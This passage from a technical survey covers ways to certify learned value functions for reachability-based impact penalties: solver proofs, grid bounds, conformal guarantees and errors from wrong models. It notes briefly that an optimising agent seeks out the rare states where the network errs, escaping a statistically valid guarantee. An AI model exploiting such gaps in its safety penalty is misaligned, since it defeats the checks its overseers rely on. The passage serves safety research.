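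Their guarantee resembles the residual bound but covers a fixed period instead of a discounted future. The error in the value is at most ε₁ + ε₂ · (time remaining), where ε₁ bounds the error at the end of the period and ε₂ bounds the residual before then. In their example, a controller accelerates an object along a line for one unit of time, and the network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

| Error limit | Time for the solver | Result |
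|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 seconds | Counterexample found |
| 0.27, after more training | 46 minutes | Proved |
| 0.243 | 92 minutes | Proved |
| 0.219 | 4 minutes | Counterexample found |

Further training could not get the error below the last limit. A proven error of 0.243 is still large, because the function that defines the starting set is −0.5 at the set's centre and 0 at its edge. The solver's running time limits the method to small networks.

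If a network takes the goal as an input, the solver could in principle treat the goal as another unknown, so that one proof would cover every target. But the example above has only three inputs (position, velocity and time), while even a small Sokoban level has dozens.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) instead bounds the values without a network. It divides a continuous space into cells and, for each cell and action, computes a region that is certain to contain every possible next state. Value iteration on the cells then gives upper and lower bounds on how well the system can reach a target while avoiding failure. With discounting, the bounds are sound after every round, so the program can stop at any time. The method then splits only the cells whose bounds don't settle whether the system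 can reach the target safely. It needs deterministic dynamics and a known limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart, and the upper bounds also need a finite set of actions.

Tabbara and colleagues tested it on systems with up to five dimensions. They refine the grid only where necessary, because a uniform five-dimensional grid with 100 divisions per dimension would have 10 billion cells.

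### Guarantees that allow a failure rate

When a proof isn't feasible, a designer can test the network on random states and use conformal prediction to turn the results into a statistical guarantee. The method measures the network's errors at random states whose true values are known, and uses one of the largest errors as a safety margin. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to a learned function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The user chooses a failure rate and a confidence level. With that confidence, the share of unsafe states in the safe set, once corrected by the margin, is at most the chosen failure rate.

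In the simplest version, the margin is the largest error among n random states. The probability that more than a fraction ε of all states have a larger error is then at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, sampling 13,809 states reduces this bound to one in a million. The program could also discard a few of the worst errors to get a smaller margin, but *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes how tolerating more outliers weakens the guarantee.

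The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, so the method is practical in cases where proofs aren't. Some versions give weaker guarantees. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold for the margin actually computed, with a stated confidence, from those that hold only on average over all the samples the program might have drawn.

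The failure rate is the main difficulty for an impact penalty. In a world with a million states, a rate of 0.1 per cent leaves up to 1,000 states where the error could be any size. The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random, but the agent seeks out the errors, as it does with sampled targets. If only one state in 2,000 has a broken vase, the network could be wrong about all of those states and the guarantee would still hold. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) lets the verifier choose its test states adaptively, but it still guarantees only a high probability of low error at unseen states.

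The test also needs true values. With an explicit model, computing a target's reachability from one state usually means solving for that target, which also gives its reachability from every other state. Sampling states therefore saves no computation, and it makes more sense to sample targets. Without a model, the agent's recorded successes support only a lower bound on reachability.

Sampling residuals instead would avoid the need for true values, but a low failure rate for residuals doesn't imply a low failure rate for values. In the corridor, 99 per cent of the residuals are zero and all the values are wrong.

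### When the model is wrong

Every bound in this section, proved or statistical, is about the model or simulator the program used. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step that a vase is intact, and γ is 0.996. The agent moves the vase from a cupboard to a high windowsill and can't get it back. In the model, the vase is safe in both places, so the auxiliary value is 250 before and after the move. A certificate correctly proves that the loss in the model is zero. In the real world, the wind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking the vase off the sill at each step. The auxiliary value after the move is then 1/(1 − 0.996 × 0.999), or about 200, so the real loss is about 50.

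The simulation lemma bounds this kind of error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the effect of wrong transition probabilities grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). In the example, the bound is 0.996 × 0.001 × 250², or about 62, somewhat more than the real error of 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the error in the model. To use either bound, the designer must know how wrong the model could be.

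Some methods also learn the system's dynamics. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses one neural network for the dynamics and another for the value function. A solver then tries to prove that the value network satisfies the required inequalities under the learned dynamics. A successful proof shows that the two networks are consistent, but the real system may still behave differently from the learned one.

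A correct model may become wrong when the system changes, and *VeRecycle* (2025) looks at how much of a guarantee a designer can keep after such a change. Errors can also enter when software turns the designer's description into the list of transitions that the checker receives. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the software that builds this list, and Kohlen and colleagues also rely on unverified code to prepare the model. If that code left out the transition in which the vase breaks, both programs would return correct bounds for a world where the vase can't break.
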